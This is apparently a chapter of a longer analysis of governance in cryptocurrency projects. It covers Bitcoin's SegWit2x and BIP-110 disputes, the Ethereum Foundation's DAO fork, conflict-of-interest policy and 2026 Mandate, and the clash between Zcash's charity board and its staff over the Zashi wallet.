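The second half of the New York Agreement, an increase in the block size, was due in November. Nodes running Core would have rejected the larger blocks, so SegWit2x needed exchanges, merchants and holders to accept its coins as the real bitcoin. Ethereum's split in 2016 had shown that both chains could survive. Traders on the exchange Bitfinex valued the planned SegWit2x coin far below the existing one, and several signatories withdrew, including F2Pool, a large mining pool. On 8 November six of the plan's leaders cancelled it, conceding that they had not built enough consensus.

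Users' refusal to accept the change worked as a safeguard, even though the companies behind it had started with most of the mining power. The number of dissenting nodes probably mattered less than the prospect that holders and exchanges would treat the new coin as inferior. The victory also hurt anyone who wanted electronic cash. The average transaction fee briefly passed $50 that December, which made small payments pointless.

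### Paying to store data

SegWit's discount was intended for signature data, but from late 2022 people used the discounted part of the block to store images and text, known as inscriptions, which they traded as collectibles. Miners earned the fees, and every node had to download the data.

A Bitcoin node's consensus rules determine which blocks it accepts. Its relay policy, which the operator can change, determines only which unconfirmed transactions it passes on to other nodes. Bitcoin has a field called OP_RETURN for attaching data to a transaction, and for years Bitcoin Core by default did not relay transactions with more than 83 bytes in that field. Miners could still include those transactions in blocks because the limit was not a consensus rule.

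Luke Dashjr, a long-standing developer, proposed extending the filter to inscriptions in September 2023, but the proposal was closed in January 2024, according to Citadel21. In April 2025 Peter Todd, another long-standing contributor, proposed removing the OP_RETURN limit at the request of an active Core developer. Core adopted a later version of this idea in June. One example in the discussion was Citrea, a venture-backed project whose design avoided the limit by putting data into outputs that looked like payments. Nodes must keep such outputs in fast memory indefinitely because nothing distinguishes them from outputs that could be spent.

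Bitcoin Core 30.0, released in October 2025, raised the default limit to 100,000 bytes, which is more than can fit in any transaction that nodes normally relay. Operators could still set it back to 83 bytes. The maximum block size did not change, so the new default did not increase the maximum amount of data a node might have to store.

Core's contributors argued that filtering had stopped working. Anyone willing to pay could send a transaction straight to a miner or find one of the few nodes that would pass it on. Direct deals favour large miners, because users approach them first. Filters also make it harder for nodes to estimate fees and slow the spread of new blocks, which also helps the largest miners. The contributors said they were not endorsing the use of Bitcoin for non-financial data.

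The best argument against them was that one miner collects a single fee for the data, while every node operator has to store and serve it indefinitely. Ohm (2025) made this point in *BIP 110*, a proposal to restrict data. Data also competes with payments for space, which raises fees and pushes people towards payment companies that can censor them. Some operators feared having to store illegal material.

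Payments work the same way, since a miner keeps the whole fee for a payment that every node must store. Ohm answered that operators willingly keep the payment history because Bitcoin could not work as money without it. The economic argument therefore depends on what one thinks Bitcoin is for, and Nakamoto's writings did not settle that. According to bortlesboat's *The BIP-110 Debate*, one camp quotes his 2010 remark that "Messages should not be recorded in the block chain", while the other quotes the Bitcoin paper, where he expected fees to eventually replace new coins as miners' income. Paid data storage is one source of such fees.

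Core had never promised to keep the 83-byte default, so raising it was not erosion as defined here. But the change did abandon a long-standing practice, and many users who objected switched to Bitcoin Knots, Dashjr's modified version of Core, which keeps stricter filters. Coin Dance's undated *Bitcoin Nodes Summary* counted 1,740 Knots nodes among 22,043 public ones, or about 8%, after removing duplicates. Protos' *Bitcoin Core versus Knots disagreements go parabolic* reports that Core's supporters claimed trackers counted many Knots nodes twice and the true share was 2.6%. Neither figure measures people or money, because one person can cheaply run many nodes.

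Switching to Knots let operators control which transactions their computers passed on, but it could not keep data out of the blockchain. If miners included transactions that the consensus rules allowed, Knots nodes had to accept the resulting blocks or leave the network.

### The attempt to ban large data

BIP-110 would have turned the restrictions into consensus rules for about a year. It would have limited most individual pieces of data to 256 bytes and OP_RETURN outputs to 83 bytes, and banned several other methods of embedding data. Coins received before the rules took effect would have been exempt. Ohm wrote the proposal, based on a draft by Dashjr.

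Todd showed that users could easily get around an early version of the proposal by putting its full text in a transaction that obeyed its rules. Ohm accepted that nobody could block data completely, but wanted to make storing it more expensive and signal that the practice was unwelcome. Ohm also acknowledged that some unusual transactions could in theory leave coins frozen or lost. Opponents therefore believed the proposal would put people's money at a small but real risk to impose a ban that determined users could evade.

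The activation plan was more aggressive than the rules. It needed signals from 55% of blocks rather than 95%. If miners did not reach that figure, then from block 961,632 onwards BIP-110 nodes would reject every block that did not signal support, as BIP 148 nodes had planned to do in 2017. But BIP 148 had required a change that most large miners had already promised to make. In the last two weeks before the BIP-110 deadline, only 51 of 2,016 blocks (2.53%) signalled support, according to The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026). All 51 came from Ocean, a mining pool where Dashjr is chief technology officer.

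The chain split on 8 August 2026. b10c's *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026) recorded a block without the signal at 19:36 UTC, which BIP-110 nodes rejected, and a competing block with the signal 36 minutes later. Miners on the BIP-110 chain found a second block that evening, and then the chain stalled. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, so a chain that loses nearly all its miners produces blocks very slowly until the next adjustment. By 11 August, the BIP-110 chain was more than 400 blocks behind the other chain.

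Two days after the split, 3,125 of 27,046 reachable nodes (almost 12%) were stuck at the end of that chain, according to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*. They could not see new transactions on the main chain. Bitcoin's price barely moved. Todd told critics of the result that a proposal with wide support among "economic actors" could have succeeded.

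A contributor to the developers' mailing list suggested marking BIP-110 as closed. One supporter of the proposal objected that it was already active, citing its two blocks and an estimated 18,000 nodes. In *BIP 110*, a reply on the same list, Murch (2026) concluded that the network had rejected the proposal. Murch and b10c had both signed Core's 2025 statement, so neither was neutral, but anyone can check the block counts.

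By November 2026 the breakaway group had replaced Bitcoin's mining algorithm so that existing mining machines could not work on its chain. The first block under the new algorithm had to contain a New York Post headline, much as Nakamoto had put one from The Times in Bitcoin's first block. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr maintained that the breakaway chain was the real Bitcoin and that the miners had staged a "hostile hard fork" by leaving it. He called the majority chain "Spamcoin". But the majority chain still followed the rules that had applied before August, so Dashjr's account holds only if BIP-110 already bound people who had never adopted it.

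### What users can refuse

Users refused larger blocks in 2017, when most of the industry wanted them, and BIP-110 in 2026, when a small group backed it to defend what it saw as the founding purpose. Their ability to refuse protects the existing rules from anyone who lacks broad support, whatever their motives. That is valuable for a currency, because holders need to know that nobody can easily change the rules on issuing or spending coins. It also gives a faithful reading of Nakamoto's paper no advantage over an unfaithful one. Users rejected both changes without ever agreeing on whether Bitcoin is cheap cash, a store of value or a ledger open to anyone who pays.

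Users also cannot stop control from concentrating when the rules stay the same. Two mining pools, Foundry and AntPool, produced more than 40% of blocks in 2025. Foundry began as a subsidiary of Digital Currency Group, which had organised the New York Agreement. Miners who join a pool usually let its operator choose which chain to work on. During the August split, the Ocean pool directed some members' machines to the BIP-110 chain for about 18 hours while those members believed they were mining on the main one. Ocean later promised them about 0.3 bitcoin in compensation.

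Bitcoin Core's programmers depend on a small number of companies and charities for funding. The developer b10c, for example, discloses a grant from the nonprofit OpenSats. No consensus rule limits what a funder may ask for. Users can reject the resulting software, but someone still has to write and maintain an alternative.

Custody more directly weakens people's ability to refuse a rule change, because they can refuse only if they check the rules themselves or can choose which coin to accept. Investors increasingly hold bitcoin through exchanges and funds. Under the prospectus of BlackRock's bitcoin fund, the largest in the United States, the fund's sponsor can decide which chain counts as Bitcoin after a split, so shareholders leave that choice to an asset manager.

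## The Ethereum Foundation: a turn towards growth and back

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. Its rules, like Bitcoin's, depend on what thousands of independent computers accept, but it also has a wealthy foundation that employs researchers and pays for much of the development. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer, proposed Ethereum in late 2013. In the summer of 2014, he and his co-founders set up the Ethereum Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit, and sold about 60 million ether, the network's future currency, for roughly $18 million in bitcoin. When the network started in July 2015, the Foundation received about 6 million ether as an endowment.

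The Foundation almost ran short of money in its first years. It had kept too much of the sale's proceeds in bitcoin, whose price fell, and Buterin estimated in September 2015 that this had cost it about $9 million. A later rise in ether's price rescued it. In November 2024 the Foundation reported a treasury of about $970 million, roughly four-fifths of it in ether. Its budget depends heavily on ether's price, though it has no shareholders and, unlike Mozilla, no dominant customer.

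Early on, the Foundation described Ethereum as a platform for applications that "run exactly as programmed", with no possibility of downtime, censorship, fraud or outside interference. Wang (2025), in *Ethereum Foundation Treasury Policy*, still called these objectives non-negotiable, although Ethereum's developers had set them aside once, in 2016.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum. Investors sent it ether in return for tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. By the end of May 2016 it had collected about $150 million, or roughly 14% of all ether. Under its terms, the code set the rules and took precedence over any written explanation of it.

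The code mistakenly sent an investor's ether before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a second program that requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, so The DAO kept paying out against a balance it had not yet updated. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's rules locked the money in a separate account for several weeks, which gave others time to debate what to do.

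Developers first proposed a soft fork that would freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it after researchers showed that attackers could use it to jam the network. That left a choice between doing nothing and a hard fork that would move the ether to a new account, from which investors could reclaim it. Opponents of the hard fork argued that The DAO had run exactly as programmed, and that if developers reversed one outcome they disliked, courts and governments could ask them to reverse others. Supporters replied that no investor had knowingly agreed to the bug in the code, and that it would be dangerous to leave one thief with several per cent of the currency when developers planned to base Ethereum's security on who owned ether.

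The people deciding had a stake in the outcome. Buterin and other Foundation figures had agreed to serve as The DAO's "curators", who checked the identity of anyone it was going to pay. The Foundation's treasury had also lost value, since the price of ether fell by about a third after the attack.

In an informal poll weighted by how much ether each voter held, about 87% of the vote favoured the hard fork, but the votes represented only around 5% of all ether. The Foundation's programmers added the change to Geth, the program that most nodes ran, and switched it on by default, though operators could refuse it. The fork took effect on 20 July 2016. A minority kept running the original chain as Ethereum Classic, whose coins have since traded at a small fraction of ether's price.

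The promise that nobody could interfere with the code was broken the first time a large part of the currency was at stake. This fits the definition of erosion, because the Foundation already depended on ether's value and keeping the promise might have reduced that value further, although sympathy for the victims would also explain the decision to reverse the theft. Dissenters were still free to fork, and they kept a ledger on which the theft was not reversed, but the majority kept the Ethereum name.

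The next request for a rescue failed. In November 2017 a bug in a popular wallet program froze more than 500,000 ether, and the company that wrote the wallet later asked for a change to the rules to release it. Ether holders narrowly rejected the change in a poll, and developers never adopted it. They may have become more committed to the principle again, or half a per cent of the currency may have been too little for them to set it aside.

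### Researchers paid by EigenLayer

Since 2022 Ethereum has relied on staking, in which people who help run the network lock up ether as a deposit and lose some of it if they cheat. EigenLayer, a venture-backed project, lets them pledge the same deposit to secure other services for extra income. This could harm Ethereum if one of those services failed and many deposits disappeared at once, so the Foundation's researchers needed to judge EigenLayer impartially.

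In May 2024 one of those researchers, Justin Drake, disclosed that he had become an adviser to EigenLayer's foundation. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake discloses advisor role at Eigen Foundation* reported that he expected to receive tokens worth millions of dollars over three years, possibly more than all his other assets combined. He promised to put the proceeds into worthy Ethereum projects and to resign if EigenLayer began acting against Ethereum's interest. The Block's *Another Ethereum researcher reveals advisor role at EigenLayer following Justin Drake* (2024) reported that a colleague, Dankrad Feist, then disclosed a similar role on the same conditions.

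These conditions left Drake to judge whether the project paying him had become harmful. He could use the proceeds for "investments" as well as donations, so he might still have profited. But he had disclosed the arrangement, and no rule prohibited it.

Aya Miyaguchi, then the Foundation's executive director, conceded that relying on culture and individual judgement "has not been sufficient" (The Block, *Ethereum Foundation says it's working to address potential conflicts of interest*, 2024). Lefteris Karapetsas, a former Ethereum engineer, replied that the Foundation should pay its people enough that they did not need outside compensation.

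The Foundation published a formal policy that November. According to The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation publishes conflict of interest policy*, it barred employees from taking outside work in exchange for assets that are hard to sell and have no known market value, which describes most tokens promised by young projects. Employees had to discuss disclosures with their team lead and the Foundation's lawyers, and the Foundation itself decides on any "rare exceptions". Drake and Feist had given up their EigenLayer roles after a public backlash a week before the policy was published, and the rule remains untested.

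### The turn towards growth

By early 2025 many ether holders were blaming the Foundation for a disappointing price. The Defiant's *Is the EF Mandate What Ethereum Needs?* summarises the complaint that Ethereum was moving too slowly and losing ground to faster competitors such as Solana. That January, Buterin announced on social media that he was personally deciding who would lead the Foundation and would do so until it had a proper board.

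Miyaguchi became president, and Hsiao-Wei Wang and Tomasz Stańczak took over daily management as co-executive directors. Wang had been a researcher at the Foundation, and Stańczak had founded Nethermind, a company that develops Ethereum software. In *The Ethereum Foundation's Next Chapter*, Wang and Stańczak (2025) promised faster decisions, measurable goals and more help for companies and institutions wanting to use Ethereum. The Foundation also helped promote a report on the "bull case" for ether, the argument that its price would rise, according to *From Division to Direction* by Johnson, whose public relations firm worked on the campaign.

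The directors changed the Foundation's focus without renouncing any of its principles. Their plan listed censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security as unchanged values, and the board made the same four compulsory a year later. The growth turn was therefore closer to honest adaptation than to erosion. Its most doubtful part was promoting ether as an investment, because the Foundation owned so much of it.

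The treasury policy of June 2025 was meant to reduce guesswork in the budget. It sets the share of the treasury that the Foundation plans to spend each year, initially 15%, and the number of years of spending it keeps in ordinary currency and similar reserves, initially 2.5. Multiplying the two gives a reserve of 37.5% of the treasury, and the rest stays in ether.

With a treasury of $1 billion, the Foundation would spend $150 million a year, hold $375 million in reserve and keep $625 million in ether. If ether's price then halved, the treasury would shrink to about $688 million, and the annual budget, at 15% of that, would fall by nearly a third to $103 million. The Foundation would not have to sell ether at the low price because its reserve would already exceed the new target. The board and management can revise both the spending rate and the reserve target, and Wang wrote that they intended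 to increase support in downturns.

Wang also planned to lower annual spending to 5% of the treasury over five years, as the Foundation's role narrowed. If the treasury held its value, this would cut the budget by two-thirds. The leaders of the growth turn had already committed the Foundation to becoming much smaller.

The Foundation had long held its ether without earning income from it. In February 2026 it started staking about 70,000 ether, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Organizational* blog. At a yield of around 3% and ether's price in early November 2026, this would bring in less than $5 million a year. The Foundation's 2022 budget was $105.4 million, so it will still depend on the market.

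That month Stańczak announced that he was leaving after less than a year. In *An update from Tomasz* (2026), he listed greater openness to institutions among his achievements and said he was happy with the Foundation's condition. He also wrote that his ability to "execute independently" was diminishing, and that Buterin had set a tone of respect for fundamentals at the start of the year. The board thanked him and appointed Bastian Aue as interim co-director (Ethereum Foundation, *Executive Leadership Update*, 2026). Aue said at the time that the Foundation's task was to see that "real permissionless infrastructure, cypherpunk at its core" got built (quoted in Blockchain Commons, *Sanctuary Exodus*). Cypherpunks are programmers who use cryptography to protect individuals from governments and companies.

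### The Mandate

On 13 March 2026 the board of the Ethereum Foundation (2026) published the Mandate, a 38-page statement of purpose. Its central idea is "self-sovereignty", meaning that users have the final say over their own data, assets and actions. The board named four properties that Ethereum must have to make this possible, abbreviated as CROPS.

| Property | What the board requires | What it rules out |
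|---|---|---|
| Censorship resistance | Nobody can selectively block valid use or gain lasting control of a critical part of the system | Kill switches and unavoidable central intermediaries |
| Open source | Anyone can inspect and fork the work | Hidden specifications and source-available licences |
| Privacy | Users choose what to disclose and to whom | Exposing more data than a task needs |
| Security | Software does what it claims and nothing else, and many people can verify it | Designs that only a few specialists understand |

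The four are indivisible, so staff cannot justify a loss of privacy with a gain in security. When two workable designs compete, staff must choose the one that gives fewer people leverage over users, even if it takes longer to finish. In the board's example, one design passes on transactions through a private network of trusted partners, who promise to open it up later, and the other is open from the start. The Foundation would support the open design because it distrusts the partners' promise.

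The board's ultimate goal is for Ethereum to pass the "walkaway test", which means that its protocol and main applications would continue to work and improve even if the Foundation and all of today's core developers disappeared. The Foundation is therefore supposed to take on only critical tasks that nobody else will reliably do, and to hand each one over once someone suitable can manage it. The board counts a decline in its own relative influence as success. It acknowledged that earlier attempts to create other stewards for Ethereum had died out, and that in many federated projects one organisation had come to dominate the rest.

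The board does not count user numbers alone as success, and wrote that "a billion users in a centralized silo" would be a failure of the mission. It still wants self-sovereignty to reach many people, and it allows compromises with centralised services if they durably reduce central control and speed up a fully independent alternative. It also told staff not to promote short-term price rises, an instruction that would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 campaign for ether.

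Projects that want the Foundation's support must pledge never to abandon their open-source licence. The pledge addresses the kind of relicensing that Redis and HashiCorp carried out, and it extends the treasury policy, which had already excluded source-available programs from the Foundation's investments. But Redis made a similar pledge in 2018 and broke it, and the Mandate includes no practical penalty for doing so. The Foundation could stop funding a project that changed its licence, but by then the project might have investors and no longer need the grant. A reciprocal licence on code with many copyright owners, as Redict had, would be harder to abandon, but the board only expressed appreciation for such licences and did not require them.

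The board wrote that no social process should override the protocol's guarantees "lightly". This wording would probably not have stopped the supporters of the 2016 fork over The DAO, who would have denied that they were acting lightly.

### Who can enforce or change it

In *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation's board called the Mandate "part constitution, part manifesto, and part guide." Unlike Debian's constitution, the Mandate has no amendment procedure, and it names no outside body that can enforce it. The board wrote it, and nothing in the text prevents a later board from replacing it.

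The Foundation also recorded the text on Ethereum's blockchain, where nobody can delete or alter it. This would help critics, because a later board could not hide what its predecessors had promised. A later board could still publish a new version, since the record does not oblige anyone to follow the text. The board wrote that the document imposes no obligation on anyone outside the Foundation.

Swiss law provides a more distant safeguard. A Swiss foundation has no owners or members, and a public supervisor checks that it uses its assets for the purpose in its founding deed. The board cannot change that purpose without official approval. Since 2024, beneficiaries, creditors, founders and current or former board members have been able to complain to the supervisor if they have an interest in the matter, but an ordinary ether holder would probably struggle to qualify. The supervisor could plausibly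 act if the Foundation spent its money on something unrelated to Ethereum. It is much less likely to intervene if the board favoured institutional customers over cypherpunks, because serving either group promotes Ethereum, although the safeguard has not been tested against a change of that kind.

In July 2026, pcaversaccio, a pseudonymous security researcher, became the board's fourth member, joining Miyaguchi, Buterin and the Swiss lawyer Patrick Storchenegger. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) described the board as a "security council" that checks whether managers' decisions match the Foundation's values. The new member had written a cypherpunk manifesto for Ethereum and, according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars, had often criticised the Foundation harshly for neglecting privacy and security. Appointing a critic is a good sign, but pcaversaccio had already advised on both the treasury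 policy and the Mandate, serves without pay and has an initial term of only one year.

### The demand that staff affirm it

The only penalty in the Mandate is a joke that many employees did not find funny. The board included the "Source Seppuku License", a satirical software licence whose users pledge to keep their code public and to kill themselves with a sword if they fail. The board added that it hoped the Foundation would fall on its own sword if it broke its promise to Ethereum.

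Kayleen Fulton, who led a team supporting the protocol's developers, sued the Foundation, Buterin, Aue and others in a US federal court in November 2026. *Ethereum Foundation Allegedly Fired Cancer Patient Who Objected to Suicide Pledge* (Torpey, 2026) describes the complaint. Fulton alleges that 79 employees voted to remove the passage from a draft and that the board kept it. On 20 March, Aue allegedly gave staff until the following Monday to commit to the Mandate or be treated as having resigned. He said the sword clause was artwork and not meant literally.

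Fulton and a colleague, Trent Van Epps, sent the board a letter signed by 53 people from the group that works on the protocol. The signatories endorsed the Mandate's general direction but refused to affirm it under threat. Aue accepted the letter as a commitment and let them keep their jobs, according to the complaint, but dismissed Fulton and Van Epps on 6 April. Fulton, who had disclosed a cancer diagnosis two weeks before her dismissal, also alleges discrimination. As of 9 November, Torpey had found no public response to the suit from the Foundation. In May, lawyers for its Singapore affiliate had denied any unlawful conduct.

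Tomlin (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation sued for firing employee who opposed 'suicide pledge'*, reports that Buterin allegedly explained to Fulton that he feared rewarding people for "making a stink" would teach everyone that a public show was the way to get results from the Foundation. No court has yet tested these claims. Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer who admires the Mandate, objected that no reasonable person could take the clause as a real request.

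An organisation that wants to keep its mission has good reason to employ people who believe in it. If each new hire came for the salary or the institutional contacts, the Foundation's purpose could drift without any vote by the board. But if Fulton's account is accurate, the Foundation used the Mandate to remove two people who agreed with its aims but had organised a protest. Employees who saw this might hesitate to object if a later board abandoned the Mandate. Debian's volunteers could resist the Dunc-Tank scheme by doing less work without losing income, but the Foundation's employees could lose their jobs if they resisted.

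### Departures and cuts

Many senior people left in 2026. defiprime's *The EF's Spring 2026 Reshuffle* counted five full-time staff who left between February and mid-May, four of them within about four weeks, and judged this a high concentration of departures but not a collapse. The five included Tim Beiko and Barnabé Monnot, two of the three people who led work on the protocol. The third, Alex Stokes, began an open-ended sabbatical. Wang resigned as co-director and board member in June, so both leaders of the turn towards growth had left.

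Commentators on social media blamed the Mandate for the departures. Protos' *Bizarre Ethereum Foundation anime letter blamed for mass resignations* is openly hostile to the document but acknowledged that no departing contributor had named it as the reason. Protos also listed Van Epps among the resignations, whereas Fulton's complaint describes a dismissal, so public announcements may be a poor guide to why people left.

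On 23 June the Foundation cut 54 jobs, about 20% of its staff. Its management described the cuts in *The EF's new structure* (2026) as part of carrying out both the Mandate and the treasury policy. It wanted to concentrate on work that only the Foundation could do, "without excessive disruption from short-term market movements". The remaining staff now work in groups for the protocol, users' access to it, user needs, community and institutions, with separate groups for operations and management.

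The cuts are weak evidence of commitment to the Mandate. Reducing the Foundation's influence is one of the Mandate's principles, but the treasury policy would have required lower spending anyway, and an organisation short of money can easily describe a layoff as a step towards decentralisation. The new structure is better evidence of how far the Foundation has turned back. The Foundation kept a group for banks, companies and governments, but told it to favour projects that protect users' privacy and let them leave. The protocol group must not work merely to make Ethereum "more marketable". So the Foundation still wants institutions to use Ethereum, but no longer treats their use as an end in itself.

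Supporters thought this was the right division of labour. The Defiant's commentator understood why people were frustrated by what they saw as a return to the "ivory tower" just as institutions were arriving, but agreed that the Foundation should protect neutrality and leave marketing to others. Critics wanted someone to take responsibility for ether's price. According to The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation cuts 20% of staff in sweeping reorganization*, the departures prompted calls for a separate organisation devoted to the price.

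### Growth work moves outside

New organisations soon took over some of the work. Four Pillars lists three that appeared in June and July 2026. Ethlabs is a research and development nonprofit funded by Ethereum co-founder Joseph Lubin and companies that hold large amounts of ether. Former members of the Foundation's enterprise team started Ethereum Institutional. The team behind the Foundation's privacy work for institutions left to form EthSystems, a company that sells privacy tools to banks.

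This follows the Mandate, since Ethereum cannot pass the walkaway test while one foundation does everything. But the new bodies are not bound by the Mandate, and they rely on for-profit companies such as BitMine, a large holder of ether. If these bodies come to employ most of the people who design Ethereum, its direction could change even while the Foundation keeps its promises. Four Pillars, which may itself hold ether, welcomes the new arrangement but argues that only the Foundation can now protect Ethereum's principles from outside capital. If so, Ethereum is still far from passing the test.

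### Policy or safeguard

The Mandate is best understood as a policy that the people who wrote it hope will become a tradition. Buterin and Miyaguchi held senior positions when the Foundation turned towards growth in 2025 and when it turned back in 2026, and neither change needed approval from members, a court or ether holders. A board with different views could change direction again just as quickly. It would face criticism from people who joined or donated work because of the Mandate, and that criticism might be effective, as it was in the EigenLayer dispute. But the 2016 fork showed how easily a published principle can be abandoned when many influential people stand to lose money.

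Ethereum's users are better protected than the Foundation's mission. They can refuse a change to the protocol, as Bitcoin's users refused SegWit2x, and several independent teams write the programs that nodes run. A board that wanted to build censorship into Ethereum therefore could not do it alone. But users cannot make the Foundation keep paying for privacy research or other work that few companies would fund because it earns nothing.

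## Zcash: a charity's board against the staff of its company

At Zcash, another digital currency, the staff had more leverage over their board than the Ethereum Foundation's employees did. In January 2026, nearly everyone at the company that led Zcash's development quit after a dispute with the charity that owned the company. Within about two months, the charity had transferred the company's main product to the team's new firm.

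Zcash started in 2016 to create private digital money. Bitcoin's ledger shows the amount of every payment and the addresses involved. Zcash users can encrypt these details, and a technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets the network check that a payment is valid without seeing them. The Electric Coin Company (ECC), led by Zooko Wilcox, built the system and published the code under an open-source licence.

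### A fifth of the new coins

Zcash copied Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins and its schedule, which halves the rate of new coins every four years. Bitcoin gives all new coins to miners, but Zcash gave them 80% and used the other 20% to reward the people behind the project. Wilcox wrote in Electric Coin Company (ECC)'s *Funding, Incentives, and Governance*, published in February 2016, that this would last four years, after which "100% of it goes to the miners". Half of all coins would be created in those four years, so the 20% share would come to 10% of the final supply. According to ECC's *Dev Fund poll shows consensus*, about 15% of new coins actually went to a group that included founders and investors, and about 5% went to ECC.

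The coin, ZEC, closed September 2020 at $58.25, according to Electric Coin Company's *Why release a transparency report?*. The network was issuing 50 ZEC every ten minutes, or 7,200 a day. At that price, the 20% share of 1,440 ZEC a day was worth about $84,000 a day, or roughly $31 million a year. ECC's 5% was worth about $21,000 a day.

No customer could cancel this income the way Google could end its payments to Mozilla, but it would expire unless the people running the network agreed to install new software that extended it.

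### Three renewals

The 20% share has survived every expiry so far, while its recipients have changed.

| Period | Who receives the 20% | Who voted on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Founders, investors and others about 15%, ECC about 5% | No public vote; the company set the terms |
| 2020–2024 | ECC 7%, Zcash Foundation 5%, grants to other developers 8% | 88 members of an advisory panel and a forum |
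| 2024–2025 | A locked reserve 12%, community grants 8% | Several community groups and, for the first time, coin holders |
| 2025–2028 | A fund that coin holders control 12%, community grants 8% | Two advisory panels, a community group and coin holders |

The first renewal followed a year of discussion and more than 20 proposals, according to Electric Coin Company's *Reaching Consensus*. The Zcash Foundation, a separate nonprofit, reported in the forum thread *Major Grants committee* that 88 of 119 eligible people had voted. The voters were allocating about $15 million a year at September's price, with issuance about to halve.

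The renewal broke the 2016 promise to miners. It fits the definition of erosion, because ECC had come to rely on the coins and would have lost them if the promise had been kept. But the discussion was public, and the payments to founders and investors ended on time.

By 2024 many people called the arrangement a "dev tax", as Electric Coin Company (ECC) acknowledged in *ECC's position on the Zcash dev fund*. The next version, described in the forum thread *Dev Fund*, ended the direct payments to ECC and the Foundation and put 12% of new coins in a reserve until the community agreed on how to spend it. Coin holders could now vote in proportion to their holdings. *Dev Fund Polling Results* compares the counts before and after one very large holder voted. The same two options led both times, but the preference for the eventual winner was clearer after that holder's vote.

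Josh Swihart, by then ECC's chief executive, wrote the current rule. Under his *Community and Coinholder Funding Model* (2025), coin holders vote on grants every three months. Votes must represent at least 420,000 ZEC, and a simple majority decides, so slightly more than 210,000 ZEC, or 1% of the final supply, can be enough to approve a grant. Applicants may vote for their own grants. All four polls favoured this model, according to Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Community Shapes the Future of Development Funding*, although ECC managed one of the panels and nobody had fixed how much weight each poll carried.

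### Giving the company to a charity

In the 2020 renewal, the community offered ECC 7% of new coins on condition that none of the money rewarded its owners for past work, but founders and investors still owned it. In October 2020 ECC asked them to donate the company to Bootstrap, a new US charity. Electric Coin Company's *ECC's owners to donate ECC* presented the donation as a way to carry out the community's wishes, because the coins would go to a charity "with no for-profit owners". ECC would keep working like a startup, under governance suited to a public mission. Mozilla had used the same structure since 2005.

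A majority of the shareholders approved the donation to Bootstrap, according to Electric Coin Company's *ECC owners approve donation to Bootstrap Project, seed Board*. They also gave up their power over who sat on ECC's board. Bootstrap's first directors came from that board and would choose all later directors. The coin holders, whose currency paid for the work, had no vote on who ran the charity. If the directors and the staff fell out, nobody else could settle the dispute by election.

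### The offer for the wallet

In 2024 ECC released Zashi, a mobile wallet for holding and spending ZEC. The wallet earned fees when users exchanged ZEC for other currencies. In October 2025 ZEC's price rose from $70 to $150 in less than a week, and an outside promoter proposed bringing in investors.

According to Bootstrap's *Understanding the Situation*, the board generally supported the idea and let Swihart manage it. A new for-profit company would acquire Zashi and some other digital assets and hire the team that had built Zashi. It would pay $1.5 million over nine years, or about $167,000 a year. The board put Zashi's annual revenue at $4 million to $5 million, so each annual payment would equal about two weeks' revenue.

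That estimate extrapolated from a single quarter in which the coin's price had soared, and it measured revenue, not profit. Even so, the total purchase price was only about four months' revenue at that rate. Swihart was also negotiating for the charity while preparing to run the company that would buy from it. The board reported that it received its first formal documents on 3 December and learned on 20 December that it had to close the deal by 1 January.

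The directors quoted a Mozilla slogan about having no shareholders to please and argued that a for-profit owner would have more reason to restrict the wallet later. They wanted either equivalent protections for users or enough money to support other open Zcash work.

### What the law required

US charity law allowed Bootstrap to sell Zashi, even to insiders, but only for a fair price and in a way that served Bootstrap's public purpose. A charity's board can best show that a sale meets these conditions if directors with no stake in it compare its terms with market evidence and record their reasons. If insiders pay too little, the tax authority can penalise them and a state attorney general can challenge the sale.

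In *We Are All Zashi*, a statement signed by four directors, Bootstrap's board warned that any donor could sue and that a court might reverse the deal. The board cited the scrutiny of OpenAI's restructuring. Donors can seldom bring such a suit, so a challenge from public officials was the more realistic danger.

The directors had a good case on price. The proposed resolution called for them to rely on three valuations, which they examined in Bootstrap's *Responding to Concerns*. The first estimated the cost of rebuilding the wallet and left out some of the assets for sale. The board never received documents for the second. The third was the buyer's own offer, and nobody had sought competing bids.

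One employee objected that the law firm Bryan Cave had called the deal "legally permissible and not uncommon". The board replied that about 15 pages of conditions followed that remark. If so, a lawful sale was possible and the dispute was about its terms. The directors therefore overstated their constraints when they said they had "no discretion on these matters". The law limited what they could approve, but they could still negotiate and choose how to treat the staff.

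### The walkout

The board published extracts from employees' emails and resignation letters beside its own replies, so it chose which complaints readers saw. One employee wrote that the team had worked "underfunded and understaffed" for years while the board was disengaged. The same employee wrote that the directors took an interest only once money was involved. Others accused the directors of wasting charitable assets by blocking investment and shares for developers. The board answered that it had helped look for funds throughout 2024 and 2025.

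The staff's strongest argument was that Zashi would be worth much less without the people who maintained it, and that anyone could copy its code. According to the board, employees warned that Bootstrap could take the $1.5 million or get "$0 as all ECC workers walk away", a threat similar to the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023. The threat also made a fair price harder to find. It reduced the value of the wallet the insiders wanted to buy, because a rival bidder would have been buying a product whose developers were about to launch a competitor.

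At the start of January the board put Swihart on paid leave and removed Paul Brigner, an ECC executive, as a director. According to employees, it told the finance director within 45 minutes of Swihart's suspension to sell about 8,000 ZEC, worth some $4 million. They called this retaliation and possible insider trading. The board said it had only enough dollars to cover seven and a half months of spending and wanted to sell about a seventh of its treasury. Selling was a sensible precaution for a charity so exposed to one currency, but the timing was bound to alarm staff who already distrusted the directors.

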